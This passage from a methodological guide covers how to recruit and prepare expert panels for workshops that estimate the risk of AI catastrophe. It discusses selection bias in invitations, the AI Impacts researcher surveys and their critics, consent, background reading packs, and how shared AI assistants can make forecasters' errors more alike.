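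Such answers come only from people who took part, so they are little help in understanding those who refuse. Groves, Presser and Dipko dealt with this problem in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They offered surveys on five topics to samples from five populations, with two levels of incentive. They already knew something about each population that related to the topics, so they could compare interested and uninterested people whether or not they answered. They tested the predictions that interested people cooperate more, that money narrows the gap, and that the gap distorts the survey's main results.

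*Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites this experiment, among other work, in support of the view that interest in a topic makes people more likely to take part. However, Groves and other colleagues published a further series of randomised experiments in 2006, with mixed results. The topic of a workshop is likely to affect who accepts, but an organiser cannot estimate the size of the effect from these studies.

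### How an invitation can double an estimate

Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people to estimate the chance of an AI disaster. If asked, 200 of them would say 20% and the other 800 would say 4%, so the average for the whole group is 7.2%. The organiser could send either of two invitations.

| Invitation | Accept from the 200 | Accept from the 800 | People seated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
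| Neutral | 10% (20 people) | 10% (80 people) | 100 | 7.2% | 4% |
| Names catastrophic risk | 30% (60 people) | 5% (40 people) | 100 | 13.6% | 20% |

Both invitations have a response rate of 10% and produce a panel of 100 people who answer honestly. The one that names catastrophic risk nearly doubles the mean and multiplies the median by five. The median is distorted more because the worried group, a minority of the field, is a majority of the panel. The median is often the safer choice when only a few people give extreme answers.

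The general formula for the bias in the mean is

**bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄**

where y is the answer a person would give, p is that person's chance of accepting, p̄ is the average of p over everyone invited, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far p and y rise and fall together. The formula follows from the fact that each person counts towards the panel's expected average in proportion to their chance of being there. That average is the mean of p × y divided by p̄. Subtracting the true mean of y leaves the covariance divided by p̄. (With a small panel this is a close approximation.) In the example, the mean of p × y is 0.2 × 0.30 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 4 = 1.36. The covariance is 1.36 − 0.10 × 7.2 = 0.64, and dividing by 0.10 gives a bias of 6.4 percentage points, which is the gap between 13.6% and 7.2%.

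The formula can also be written as

**bias = r × (σₚ / p̄) × σᵧ**

where r is the correlation between people's chances of accepting and their answers, and the two σs are standard deviations. The bias disappears if everyone in the field agrees, if everyone is equally likely to accept, or if acceptance has nothing to do with opinion. On AI catastrophe opinions differ enormously, so even a weak link matters. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, acceptance chances vary by half their mean, and the correlation is only 0.2, the bias is 2 points.

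A self-selected group's views can differ widely from those of researchers in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who came to an event on AI existential risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was in the 40–60% band, and their mean was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Self-selection explains only part of this gap, because the two groups came from different populations, the Harvard question had slightly different wording and answer options, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

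A representative answer may not be accurate. If the true chance of the disaster in the example were 15%, the skewed panel would be much closer to it than the balanced one. The worried people might have studied the question more carefully than anyone else. An organiser who believes this should choose them for their knowledge or forecasting record and tell readers so, because an invitation that appeals to worried people selects for conviction, whether or not they are skilled.

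### Response rates, tone and money

A high response rate may not mean that a sample is sound, though organisers often treat it as a sign that it is. Under the formula, doubling everyone's chance of accepting leaves the bias unchanged. A meta-analysis of 59 studies by Groves and Peytcheva (2008) also found the response rate to be a poor guide to bias.

In an experiment by Woronkowicz and colleagues, the wording of an email changed who answered but not how many people did. They invited 20,651 students at an American university to take a survey about campus activities. A random half received a formal email that began "Dear" and gave the student's full name. The other half received a chatty one that began "Hey", with looser grammar and more exclamation marks.

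| | Formal email | Informal email |
|---|---|---|
| Men who responded | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| Women who responded | 24.7% | 26.1% |
| All who responded | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| Men as a share of respondents | 35.8% | 31.9% |

The informal email significantly reduced men's responses, but a small increase in women's responses cancelled this out, so the overall response rate showed no effect of tone. A man in a focus group had objected to the informal tone beforehand, saying "I'm not friends with the survey." The effect is small, and it may not hold for AI experts deciding whether to give up a day, because the study tested students asked to fill in a seven-minute survey. Workshop organisers can still use the same check by counting acceptances separately for each group whose views might differ.

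Payment gives people who don't care about the topic a reason to come, but it doesn't always reduce bias. *Science and survey management* suggests that larger incentives may help recruit such people, citing the original work on leverage-salience theory. However, *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) found that higher payments increased both participation and bias in one Norwegian survey. Norway's statistical agency invited a random sample of adults to the survey, which was about work during the 2020 lockdown, and randomly varied the payment it offered. The researchers could measure the bias directly because official records covered both participants and non-participants.

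Dutz and colleagues attribute nonresponse bias to two groups of people. Some saw the invitation but declined because the payment was too low, while others never saw it. Both groups differed from the participants in their work and earnings, but in opposite directions.

Payment can then make a panel's average less accurate. Suppose a third of the experts in a field would accept an unpaid invitation and answer 6% to a question about AI. Another third are academics who would decline it and would answer 2%, and the rest are company engineers who never open such emails and would answer 10%. The field's true average is 6%, and the unpaid panel matches it by luck, because the two missing groups' answers cancel out. A fee persuades the academics to take part, but the engineers still don't see the invitation. The response rate doubles, and the panel's average falls to 4%. The organiser would have done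 better to also find another way to reach the engineers, perhaps through a colleague they trust.

The Norwegian data also cast doubt on the usual correction, which is to give more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. Adjusting for many known characteristics removed little of the bias, and some common weighting methods made it worse. An AI panel with the right numbers of women, professors and company staff could still have an unrepresentative mix of opinions. This is a good reason to recruit people by their earlier views as well as by their field.

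### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, has made the fullest attempt to keep an invitation from shaping the answers about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round. The team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They announced the survey in advance, then sent individual invitations and at least four reminders. In the emails, they described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

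The researchers tested whether payment would increase the response rate. They offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to people at 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. In total, 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those with working addresses.

Müller and Bostrom took the opposite approach in an earlier poll. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed four groups, including people at conferences on artificial general intelligence and members of a Greek association of AI researchers. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), their email carried both their names and said they would use the results in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Recipients who knew Bostrom's work could guess what the poll was about. Response rates differed between the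 groups.

A vague topic does not by itself attract many participants. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2024 survey that used a similar list of published researchers, who were told only that the subject related to AI. Of the 9,407 who received the email, 6.2% took part.

Because 85% of the researchers did not respond, Grace and colleagues checked whether non-respondents differed from respondents. They looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

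Some of these gaps had little effect on the results or made them less alarming. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the field. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of disaster, so including more of them would probably have made the results more worrying. The low response from industry is a warning to workshop organisers, who may need people from industry more than anyone else.

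Checking respondents' opinions is more useful than checking their demographics, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, reports such a check. The survey had asked how much people had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had at most discussed the subject a few times, so they are unlikely to have taken part because it alarmed them. They gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. A large turnout of the people most worried about AI therefore did not produce the 5% median.

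### The critics and the later round

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that several researchers were still unhappy with the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions, saying that many took the perspective of people who expect AI to cause doom. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it, because the questions did not explain how extinction would happen. Others pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

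Mitchell had also ignored the invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suggested that the survey would attract people who get less email and are more eager to be heard, and that these people tend to be junior. The low response among highly cited researchers fits this guess. Dietterich's refusal is a different problem, because he refused over the survey's content. The vague invitation hid that content only until he saw the questions.

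There is a limit to how much refusals like Dietterich's could have mattered. Besides the 2,778 respondents, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Suppose all 492 would have given less than 5%, and exactly half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Adding the 492 would reduce the share giving 5% or more from half to about 42%. The median would fall below 5%, but a large minority of researchers would still see a substantial risk.

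The many researchers who never opened the survey could still hold different views from those who answered. If the true share of researchers at 5% or more were a third instead of a half, that third would have to respond at twice the rate of their colleagues, or 22.5% against 11.25%. That is possible, but it would be a strong effect for an email that does not mention risk. It also fits poorly with the fact that 95% of the people who started the survey finished it.

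Another of AI Impacts' defences is weaker. In 2022 it tried various logos and affiliations on the invitation, including some from organisations known for their concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. The test was informal, and other parts of the email also varied. More importantly, two invitations can attract different kinds of people at the same rate, as in the worked example, where both had a 10% response rate. A better test would compare the answers of people who received different logos.

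Grace replied to the complaint about content that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers regard extinction as a real concern, even if other risks deserve attention too. That is a fair defence of asking the question, but it does not answer Dietterich's further point that most respondents were probably not carrying out a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues themselves warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to what will happen.

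AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. About a tenth of those contacted took part, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania. The 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction or a similar disaster gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

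The median doubled from 5% to 10% in a little over a year, but the mean barely moved from its 2023 level of 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The response rate also fell from 15% to about 10%, so some of the change could come from who answered. The new figures make it harder to dismiss the earlier 5% as an exaggeration, but they don't measure how far opinion moved.

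### What the wording suggests to those who accept

An invitation affects who attends, but it can also affect participants' judgements, because it is the first thing they learn about the workshop. A title such as "Preventing AI catastrophe" presupposes a catastrophe to prevent, so participants may conclude that the organiser has evidence of one or would welcome high estimates. Even someone who doesn't care about the organiser's opinion may spend the following weeks thinking mostly about how things could go wrong. The sponsor's name can have a similar influence. Woronkowicz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that sponsorship affects both people's willingness to answer and the answers they give.

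Quoting numbers in the invitation is even riskier. An organiser might cite the 5% median from AI Impacts to show that the subject is serious. The figure is accurate, but it gives every participant the same anchor before they make their first private estimate. If it appears anywhere, it belongs in the background reading, alongside lower and higher figures.

The experiments described above measured who took part and, in the Norwegian case, how participants differed from everyone else. They did not score the judgements of expert panels, so the claim that a neutral invitation leads to better estimates rests on the arithmetic of selection and on psychological research on anchoring.

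An organiser with a large panel could test the effect of wording by sending everyone the same neutral invitation. After people have accepted, a random half would receive a project statement titled "AI and the risk of mass-casualty events", and the rest one titled "Preventing mass-casualty events from AI". The titles could not have influenced who accepted, so a difference between the two groups' first private estimates would show the effect of the wording alone. If the organiser sent two versions of the invitation instead, a difference could also come from who accepted each version.

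Testing whether two invitation titles lead to different estimates takes more people than most workshops have. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing two groups of 50 gives a standard error of 2 points, which is small enough to reliably detect only a fairly large effect. With two groups of 8, the standard error is 5 points. Organisers who run several workshops could use the same pair of titles each time and pool the results.

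### What a workshop has to disclose

AI Impacts could be vague about its survey's subject because taking part required little. Respondents took a median of about 16 minutes, answered alone, and could skip all but one question or close the page. A workshop participant, by contrast, gives up a day or more, reads material beforehand and defends opinions in front of colleagues, some of whom may work for competitors. An employee of an AI company may need permission from a manager, who will want to know what the workshop is about.

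A vague invitation only delays refusals, because the background reading reveals the subject. If 15% of a 16-person panel withdrew on seeing the real questions, as 15% of those who opened the AI Impacts survey did, the organiser would lose two or three people with little time to replace them. Those who left would probably also differ in opinion from those who stayed, which would make the panel less balanced.

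There is also an ethical reason, since consent means little if people do not know what they are agreeing to. Before accepting, candidates should know the subject, how much time it will take, who is paying, what the organiser will publish and how to withdraw. They should also know whether anyone will record the discussion and who will have access to the recording. The short email can cover the subject, time and funding, and the accompanying project statement and consent form can cover the rest.

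Organisers should ask separately for permission to publish a participant's name. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts about AI systems with subjective experience, lists 26 participants who explicitly agreed to be named and thanks the others anonymously. Organisers should use another question to ask whether they may link a name to an estimate, because someone may be happy to appear on a list of participants but unwilling to have an employer read that they put the chance of disaster at 30%.

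Anonymity is difficult to guarantee in a small group. If a panel has only one insurance analyst and the report gives "the insurance analyst's estimate", anyone with the list of participants can work out whose it is. The organiser can avoid this by publishing results only for groups of several people, such as the regulator, the emergency planner and the government tester combined, and can explain this in the consent form. Participants will also learn things about one another during the discussion, so the organiser's promise not to identify people cannot guarantee that others will keep their identities private.

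### Two invitations compared

An invitation can be open enough for consent and still be worded in many ways. The two invitations below are for the 16-person workshop on whether AI will, within ten years, contribute to an event that kills more than a million people. Both have the same organiser and funder.

| Line | Invitation A | Invitation B |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Preventing AI catastrophe: an urgent expert workshop | Expert workshop: AI and the risk of mass-casualty events over the next ten years |
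| Sponsor | Our funder works to protect humanity from advanced AI. | Our funder also supports work to reduce risks from AI. It will not see individual answers or edit the report. |
| Purpose | Half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction. Help us show governments how serious the danger is. | You will estimate the chance that AI contributes to an event that kills more than a million people. We will publish the full range of estimates, whatever it is. |
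| Other participants | Two leading voices on AI risk have already agreed to come. | We are inviting people from AI companies, universities, government, public health and insurance. Some consider the risk serious and others consider it negligible. You will receive the list of names three weeks before the workshop. |
| Pay | We cannot offer a fee, but you will be helping a vital cause. | We pay $1,500 for the day plus travel, or give the fee to a charity you choose. |

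The title in B still names an alarming subject, because leaving it out would mislead people about the questions. But "risk of" leaves open how large the risk is, while "preventing" and "urgent" in A suggest that it is large. With a blander title, such as "The future of AI", a wider range of people would probably accept at first, but more would probably withdraw later.

Both sponsor lines disclose the funder's interest in AI risk. A sceptic may decline an invitation that contains either line, and the organiser has to accept that, since leaving the interest out would be dishonest and easy to discover. B also promises two limits on the funder's influence, which gives a wavering sceptic a reason to accept, but the organiser must be able to keep both promises.

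The purpose line is the most harmful part of A. It gives participants an anchor and reveals the conclusion the organiser wants. It also gives someone who puts the risk at 0.1% no reason to come, since that estimate would not help show how serious the danger is. In B, the organiser asks for an estimate and explains what will happen to it.

Naming eminent participants can make a workshop look worthwhile, but it also attracts people who admire them. If the named guests are known for warning about AI, their admirers will probably lean the same way, and other panel members may hesitate to disagree with the guests. Recruiting through personal contacts has a similar effect. According to SMARTmania, the non-profit group Palisade Research used its own contacts to find current and former staff of leading AI companies for filmed interviews about AI risk. The group acknowledges that those who agreed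 mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

People on both sides can see from the description of the panel in B that others will share their view. The description may also appeal to those who enjoy an argument, so it is not perfectly neutral either. Sending the list three weeks before the workshop lets people withdraw if, for instance, a direct competitor is on it, and gives the organiser time to find a replacement.

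The fee in B is based on the rate AI Impacts paid, $50 for 16 minutes, which is about $188 an hour or $1,500 for an eight-hour day. An unpaid workshop favours people whose employers count attendance as part of their job and people who care enough about the subject to come for free. The fee may do little to attract well-paid engineers, and a shorter online session may attract them more. The charity option helps people whose employers forbid outside payments.

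Even a careful invitation can bring in a one-sided panel, so the organiser should find out what the people who decline think. AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in its 2024 round, but only 12 of the tens of thousands it had contacted replied. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as a worry that the research would help campaigns to slow AI down. The organiser of a workshop with 85 candidates can do much better by telephoning those who decline and asking for one rough estimate, which takes a minute. If the median estimate is 1% among those who declined and 10% among those who accepted, the organiser learns how one-sided the panel is while there is still time to invite more people.

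The order in which people accepted can also hint at the views of those who never replied. If people who needed two reminders give much lower first estimates than those who accepted on the first day, the estimates of people who never replied may be lower still. This pattern can mislead on its own. In the Norwegian survey, people who never saw the invitation differed from participants in one direction, and people who refused it differed in the other. Calling a few of the candidates who never replied would show whether the same is true of the panel.

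## Preparing the background reading

Once people have accepted the invitation, the organiser has to decide what they should read before making their first estimate. Panel members learn things they did not know from a good evidence pack, but they are also all exposed to the same omissions and mistakes.

Researchers have seldom tested whether background reading improves a group's judgement. Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues (1998), in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, found only two studies that looked directly at how information affects consensus groups in health care. They still advised organisers to give everyone a review of the research early, though none of their reasons was that the group would be right more often. They argued that information changes opinions and that groups are more likely to discuss what all members have read. They also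 expected a review to make the task seem a matter of evidence and to bring members' arguments closer to the research, and they thought a common starting point might help the group work together.

### An experiment with and without a literature review

The most direct test comes from the English research programme described earlier, in which general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals rated four treatments for three conditions. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes the design. The researchers invited almost 3,000 people from national random samples, and 177 took part in 16 groups that met in person. Half of the groups received a systematic review of the research. Half contained only GPs, and the others were mixed. Half had to assume the health service's real budget, and the others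 an ideal one. There were two groups for each of the eight combinations.

Participants first rated 64 scenarios by post, on a scale from 1 to 9. In one scenario, they judged whether cognitive behavioural therapy was a good option for a patient with irritable bowel syndrome who showed signs of depression. At the meeting, they saw their own ratings beside the group's, discussed each scenario and rated it again in private.

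The groups' judgements agreed with the research evidence in 51% of 192 scenarios (consistent with 12 pairings of treatment and condition in each of 16 groups). In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) measured how far members' ratings in the same groups lay from their group's median.

| What the researchers varied | Agreement with the research | Disagreement within the group |
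|---|---|---|
| Literature review given or withheld | More likely with the review | No significant effect |
| GPs only or a mixed panel | More likely with GPs only | No significant effect |
| Real or ideal budget | No effect | No significant effect |

Groups were also more likely to agree with the research when it fitted what clinicians already believed. Recordings of four of the discussions showed participants weighing the research against their own experience and their opinions of research in general.

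Carpenter and colleagues found that participants generally became more favourable to treatment between the two rounds, and that those without the review moved 0.16 points less, a small difference on a nine-point scale. Sixteen groups are too few to rule out a modest effect on disagreement. Still, reading can shift a whole panel's ratings in one direction while leaving its members as far apart as before, and an organiser who judges a pack only by how well the panel agrees afterwards will miss that shift.

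The GP-only groups did better, but that is a weak reason to leave specialists out. In their review of the wider literature, Hutchings and Raine still prefer mixed groups because they can consider a wider range of opinions.

### Agreement with the evidence and accuracy

The measure of success in this experiment favoured the groups with the review. The researchers compared each group's ratings with the published research, and half of the groups had just received a summary of that research, which very likely helped them. A group may also have good reasons to depart from the literature, for example if the trials left out patients like the ones its members treat. Raine, Sanderson and Black accept in *Developing clinical guidelines* that no standard exists for checking whether a consensus-based guideline is valid. The experiment shows that people use a review when they have one, but it cannot show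 that their judgements became more accurate.

Good evidence also makes agreement easier to reach. Murphy and colleagues describe a Canadian conference on caesarean birth whose panel received literature reviews and rated scenarios before and after meeting. Where good research existed, the panel largely or fully agreed on 85% of scenarios beforehand and 97% afterwards. Where research was weak, conflicting or absent, it agreed on 30% beforehand and 38% afterwards. But there were six times as many poorly researched scenarios, so 73 of the 104 scenarios on which the panel ended up agreeing had no good research behind them.

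Most questions about AI catastrophe fall into the same category as the poorly researched scenarios. A reading pack can establish what an AI system scored on a test last month, and will probably help the panel agree on it. Because no pack can establish how likely a disaster is, any agreement on that must come from something other than the reading.

### How true statements can tilt a panel

An accurate background pack can still sway its readers. Murphy and colleagues report an experiment in which people responsible for health policy said how strongly they would support paying for a breast screening programme. They read four versions of one trial's results, presented as four different trials. Average support was 79% when the benefit was given as a 34% reduction in relative risk, and 38% when it was given as a 0.06% reduction in absolute risk. Only three of the 140 respondents said they had noticed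 that all four versions summarised the same data.

Writers on AI often have to choose whether to describe a change in risk in relative or absolute terms. If an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, a writer can truthfully say that it triples the chance or that it adds 2 in 100,000. The reading pack should give the starting rate and the new rate so that readers can work out both comparisons themselves.

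Presenting a figure in both positive and negative terms does not always produce a balanced reading. In one experiment, radiologists in training chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they saw survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 47% when they saw death rates and 40% when they saw both, so the death rates seem to have influenced them more. If an organiser describes a defence as stopping 70% of attacks and letting 30% through, readers may remember the 30%. A vivid scenario can have a similar effect by making one route to disaster easier to imagine than the others.

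A background pack also affects some readers more than others. At several medical consensus conferences, people who said the information was new to them also reported changing their opinions more (a correlation of 0.77), and the experts found less of it new. In a mixed AI panel, the pages on AI will therefore probably change an emergency planner's opinions more than a company engineer's. Unlike the engineer, the planner can't spot a misleading test result and has to take it on trust.

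### A full dossier or the bare minimum

Organisers in different fields have drawn opposite conclusions from these risks. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, wants experts to have as much of the relevant information as possible. For workshops that use its Sheffield method, in which experts discuss their way to a joint judgement, EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) tells organisers to collect data widely, send the experts a digest with its sources, and ask them what is missing. Someone then goes through all the evidence again at the workshop, because people lean on whatever they read recently or found striking, and a fresh review makes each item equally easy to recall. In later training courses for EFSA, such a digest is called an evidence dossier.

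In their study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues included past data and trends only where these were already public and necessary to make a question clear, because they feared that background figures would anchor people's estimates. They did not test whether leaving out the other data helped, and it may have made the estimates less accurate, since last year's value is often a good forecast of this year's.

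A general version of the earlier example, in which ten experts read a misleading figure, shows when each policy makes sense. If n unbiased experts make independent errors with standard deviation σ, and each moves a fraction w of the way towards a figure that is wrong by d, the expected squared error of their average changes from σ²/n to

**(1 − w)²σ²/n + w²d²**

so the figure improves the average only if

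**d² < (σ²/n) × (2 − w)/w**

Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 percentage points, and each expert moves halfway towards a figure in the background reading (w = ½). A single expert's estimate improves on average if the figure is within about 17 points of the truth. If the experts' errors are independent, the average of ten estimates improves only if the figure is within about 5.5 points, because averaging has already cancelled out much of the error. With a more realistic correlation of 0.4 between errors, the panel's average has an expected squared error of 46 instead of 10 before the experts see the figure, and a figure within about 12 points will improve it.

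A full dossier is sensible when panel members know little about part of the question or all have the same gap in their knowledge, and the bare minimum when they already know the data, can look it up, or have independent knowledge they would neglect after seeing a prominent number. The reef study fits the second description fairly well. An AI workshop fits both, because a biosecurity specialist may know a great deal about outbreaks but little about AI. The organiser can provide full evidence on the parts of the question and withhold direct numerical answers to it, such as other people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, until everyone has made a first estimate.

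### Length, authorship and review

There is little research on what makes a good dossier. Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)*, note that EFSA has no best-practice guidance for writing one. Their own criteria, which are informed opinion drawn from their courses, are that a dossier should stick to the question, avoid too much information, put evidence from several sources into tables, and set out the uncertainties beside the data.

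The case for a short pack is fairly strong. According to research that Murphy and colleagues cite, experts use no more information than novices do, and both usually use less than they have. Experts are better at picking out what is relevant, but only within their own field, and nobody on a mixed panel is an expert in every field it covers. EFSA also doubts that busy experts read written training material carefully. Ten pages is a reasonable limit for one question, with links to further reading.

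Leading specialists have opinions to defend, so someone else may be better placed to write the background reading. Murphy and colleagues recommend involving methodologists, people trained to judge the quality of research, though they acknowledge that no study demonstrates the benefit. Raine and colleagues add that the methodologists should record every judgement they make about conflicting evidence. For an AI workshop, someone experienced in systematic reviews could write the reading, and an AI specialist could correct technical errors.

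The author will still have blind spots, and so will any single reviewer. In an experiment described by Murphy and colleagues, parapsychologists and members of sceptical organisations each received a report of an invented study of the paranormal. Both groups rated the report more highly when its results agreed with their existing beliefs. The organiser should therefore send the draft to one reviewer who thinks the AI risk is high and another who thinks it is low. Each can add missing evidence and correct errors, but neither can delete the other's additions. If one reviewer raises thirty objections and the other none, the draft is probably lopsided.

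Earlier forecasts are the hardest material to place in a dossier. Sahlin and colleagues list previous judgements among its useful contents, and a panel that never sees them may waste time rediscovering old arguments. But other people's estimates strongly anchor participants' own, so earlier forecasts are best put on a separate page that participants receive after making their first private estimate.

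It also helps to have an estimate from before anyone reads the pack, because comparing it with the next one shows which way people moved. The organiser may already have one from the screening question used to balance the panel. If the organiser asks for a more careful estimate at that stage, people may become attached to a number they gave before understanding the question. The reading also doesn't account for all later movement. In one forecasting experiment in Murphy and colleagues' review, people who simply answered a second time became more accurate about when events would happen, and feedback from others brought no further improvement. To separate the effect of reading from that of answering again, the organiser could give a random half of the panel the pack before the first estimate and the other half straight after it, so that everyone has read it before the discussion. With eight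 people in each half, only a very large effect would be detectable.

### How old the AI evidence may be

Raine and colleagues suggest that medical guideline groups repeat their search for evidence every two years, and meet sooner if something major appears. Evidence about AI can go out of date within two months. A pack finished in August 2026 for a workshop in October could have stated correctly that AI had never solved a Millennium Prize problem. By the time the panel met, AI had solved one. Participants who relied on the pack would have started with an outdated picture of AI, and probably put dangerous capabilities too far in the future.

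Recently published research can already be out of date. The answers in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers were 21 months old when it came out. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models' Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, about twice as bad as the human community's 0.084. The paper appeared in May 2026, when those models were already old. An organiser who presented these scores as current in a reading pack would suggest that AI forecasts far worse than people do, but the Forecasting Research Institute has found newer models roughly level with superforecasters.

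Because AI systems keep improving, old evidence nearly always understates their current abilities and so adds to the panel's bias. Each result in the pack should include the model's name and the test date. The organiser should recheck these results just before sending the pack, and send everyone a one-page update if something important changes before first estimates are due. Evidence about how hospitals cope with epidemics, or how slowly companies repair their software, can be several years old without much harm.

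### Preparing with the same AI assistant

Many participants will prepare with an AI assistant, so their background reading will include material the organiser has not checked. The assistant may well make them more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. The study did not isolate the reason, which might be that the assistant supplied facts or that answering its questions made people think harder.

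Consulting several AI assistants has mixed results. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports experiments in which people predicted outcomes such as income and reoffending, then saw the predictions of a set of AI systems and could revise their own. Accuracy improved in most cases with three systems, whether or not the systems agreed, but it did not improve significantly with five when they split almost evenly. These were individual decisions on everyday prediction tasks, so they provide little evidence about a panel's average.

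The danger for a panel is that its members' errors become more alike. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three models, so having members use rival products would restore little independence. That figure somewhat overstates the faults the models share, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, even if they work independently.

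Spiro also looked for signs that AI had already influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no significant influence from AI. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most people, so they may be less likely to copy AI's answers. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI would not influence workshop participants.

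The algebra for a misleading figure also applies to an assistant's answer. If ten experts with independent errors each move halfway towards an answer that is wrong by between 5.5 and 17 points, each becomes more accurate on average, but their combined estimate gets worse. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.4, this happens when the answer is wrong by between about 12 and 17 points. Participants could therefore truthfully report that the assistant had helped them even though the panel had lost accuracy. None of these studies compared panels that shared an assistant with panels that did not, so the size of the loss in practice is unknown.

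Experiments on AI models alone suggest that adding copies of the same model helps little. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had models review one another's forecasts on 202 questions. Three different models with the same information improved by about 4% on a standard measure of forecast error, but three copies of one model did not improve. Extra background information did not help the models either.

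Participants could be allowed to use AI assistants to find sources, explain technical terms and check arithmetic, but not to ask for a probability, or for a summary of the case for and against, until they have made their first estimate. This rule is more workable than a ban, which would be hard to enforce and would deprive participants of useful help. Participants should also note which assistant they used and for what. If those who used the same one give unusually similar reasons, the facilitator can ask where the reasons came from.

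### Contents of a ten-page pack

This pack is for the same 16-person workshop on whether AI will contribute to an event that kills more than a million people. Participants receive the first nine pages three weeks before the meeting and the tenth after making their first private estimates.

| Page | Contents | Notes for the author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question, with definitions of "contribute", "event" and the time limit | Include two borderline cases, such as a war in which AI chose some of the targets. Give no example probability. |
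| 2 | Who wrote, reviewed and paid for the pack, the date of the last search, and the rule on AI assistants | Say which reviewer expects high risk and which expects low risk. |
| 3 | Past events that killed more than a million people | Count them with and without wars and famines, because the choice changes the base rate. |
| 4 | What current AI systems can do that bears on the question | Name the model and test date for every result. Recheck this page last. |
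| 5 | How fast those abilities have changed, and what earlier forecasts of them got wrong | Show forecasts that were too high as well as those that were too low. |
| 6 | Deliberate misuse, from the first plan to mass deaths | List every step an attacker must complete, including those where AI offers no help. |
| 7 | Loss of control over an AI system | Separate behaviour seen in tests from behaviour that people only predict. |
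| 8 | Defences, emergency response and delays in adopting technology | Give failure rates and success rates in the same table. |
| 9 | The best case for a high estimate and the best case for a low one | Each reviewer writes half a page, without giving a number, and names the fact that would most change their mind. |
| 10 | Earlier forecasts of AI catastrophe | Order them from lowest to highest. Give each one's date, exact question and type of forecaster. |

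Page 9 is the most likely to cause arguments before the workshop, but the author should not blend its two halves into a compromise. At the meeting, the facilitator can review pages 3 to 8 in about twenty minutes and then ask what is missing. Everyone has read the same ten pages, so the group will tend to discuss their contents first, and a fact that only the hospital's security chief knows may never come up unless someone asks for it.

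## Training participants and wording the questions

Many AI experts have never had to say whether a risk is 1% or 5%. Before participants make their first private estimates, an organiser can teach them to think in probabilities, start from base rates (how often something has happened in comparable cases) and give ranges wide enough to reflect their uncertainty. The organiser also has to make sure everyone interprets each question the same way.

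### What an hour of training achieved

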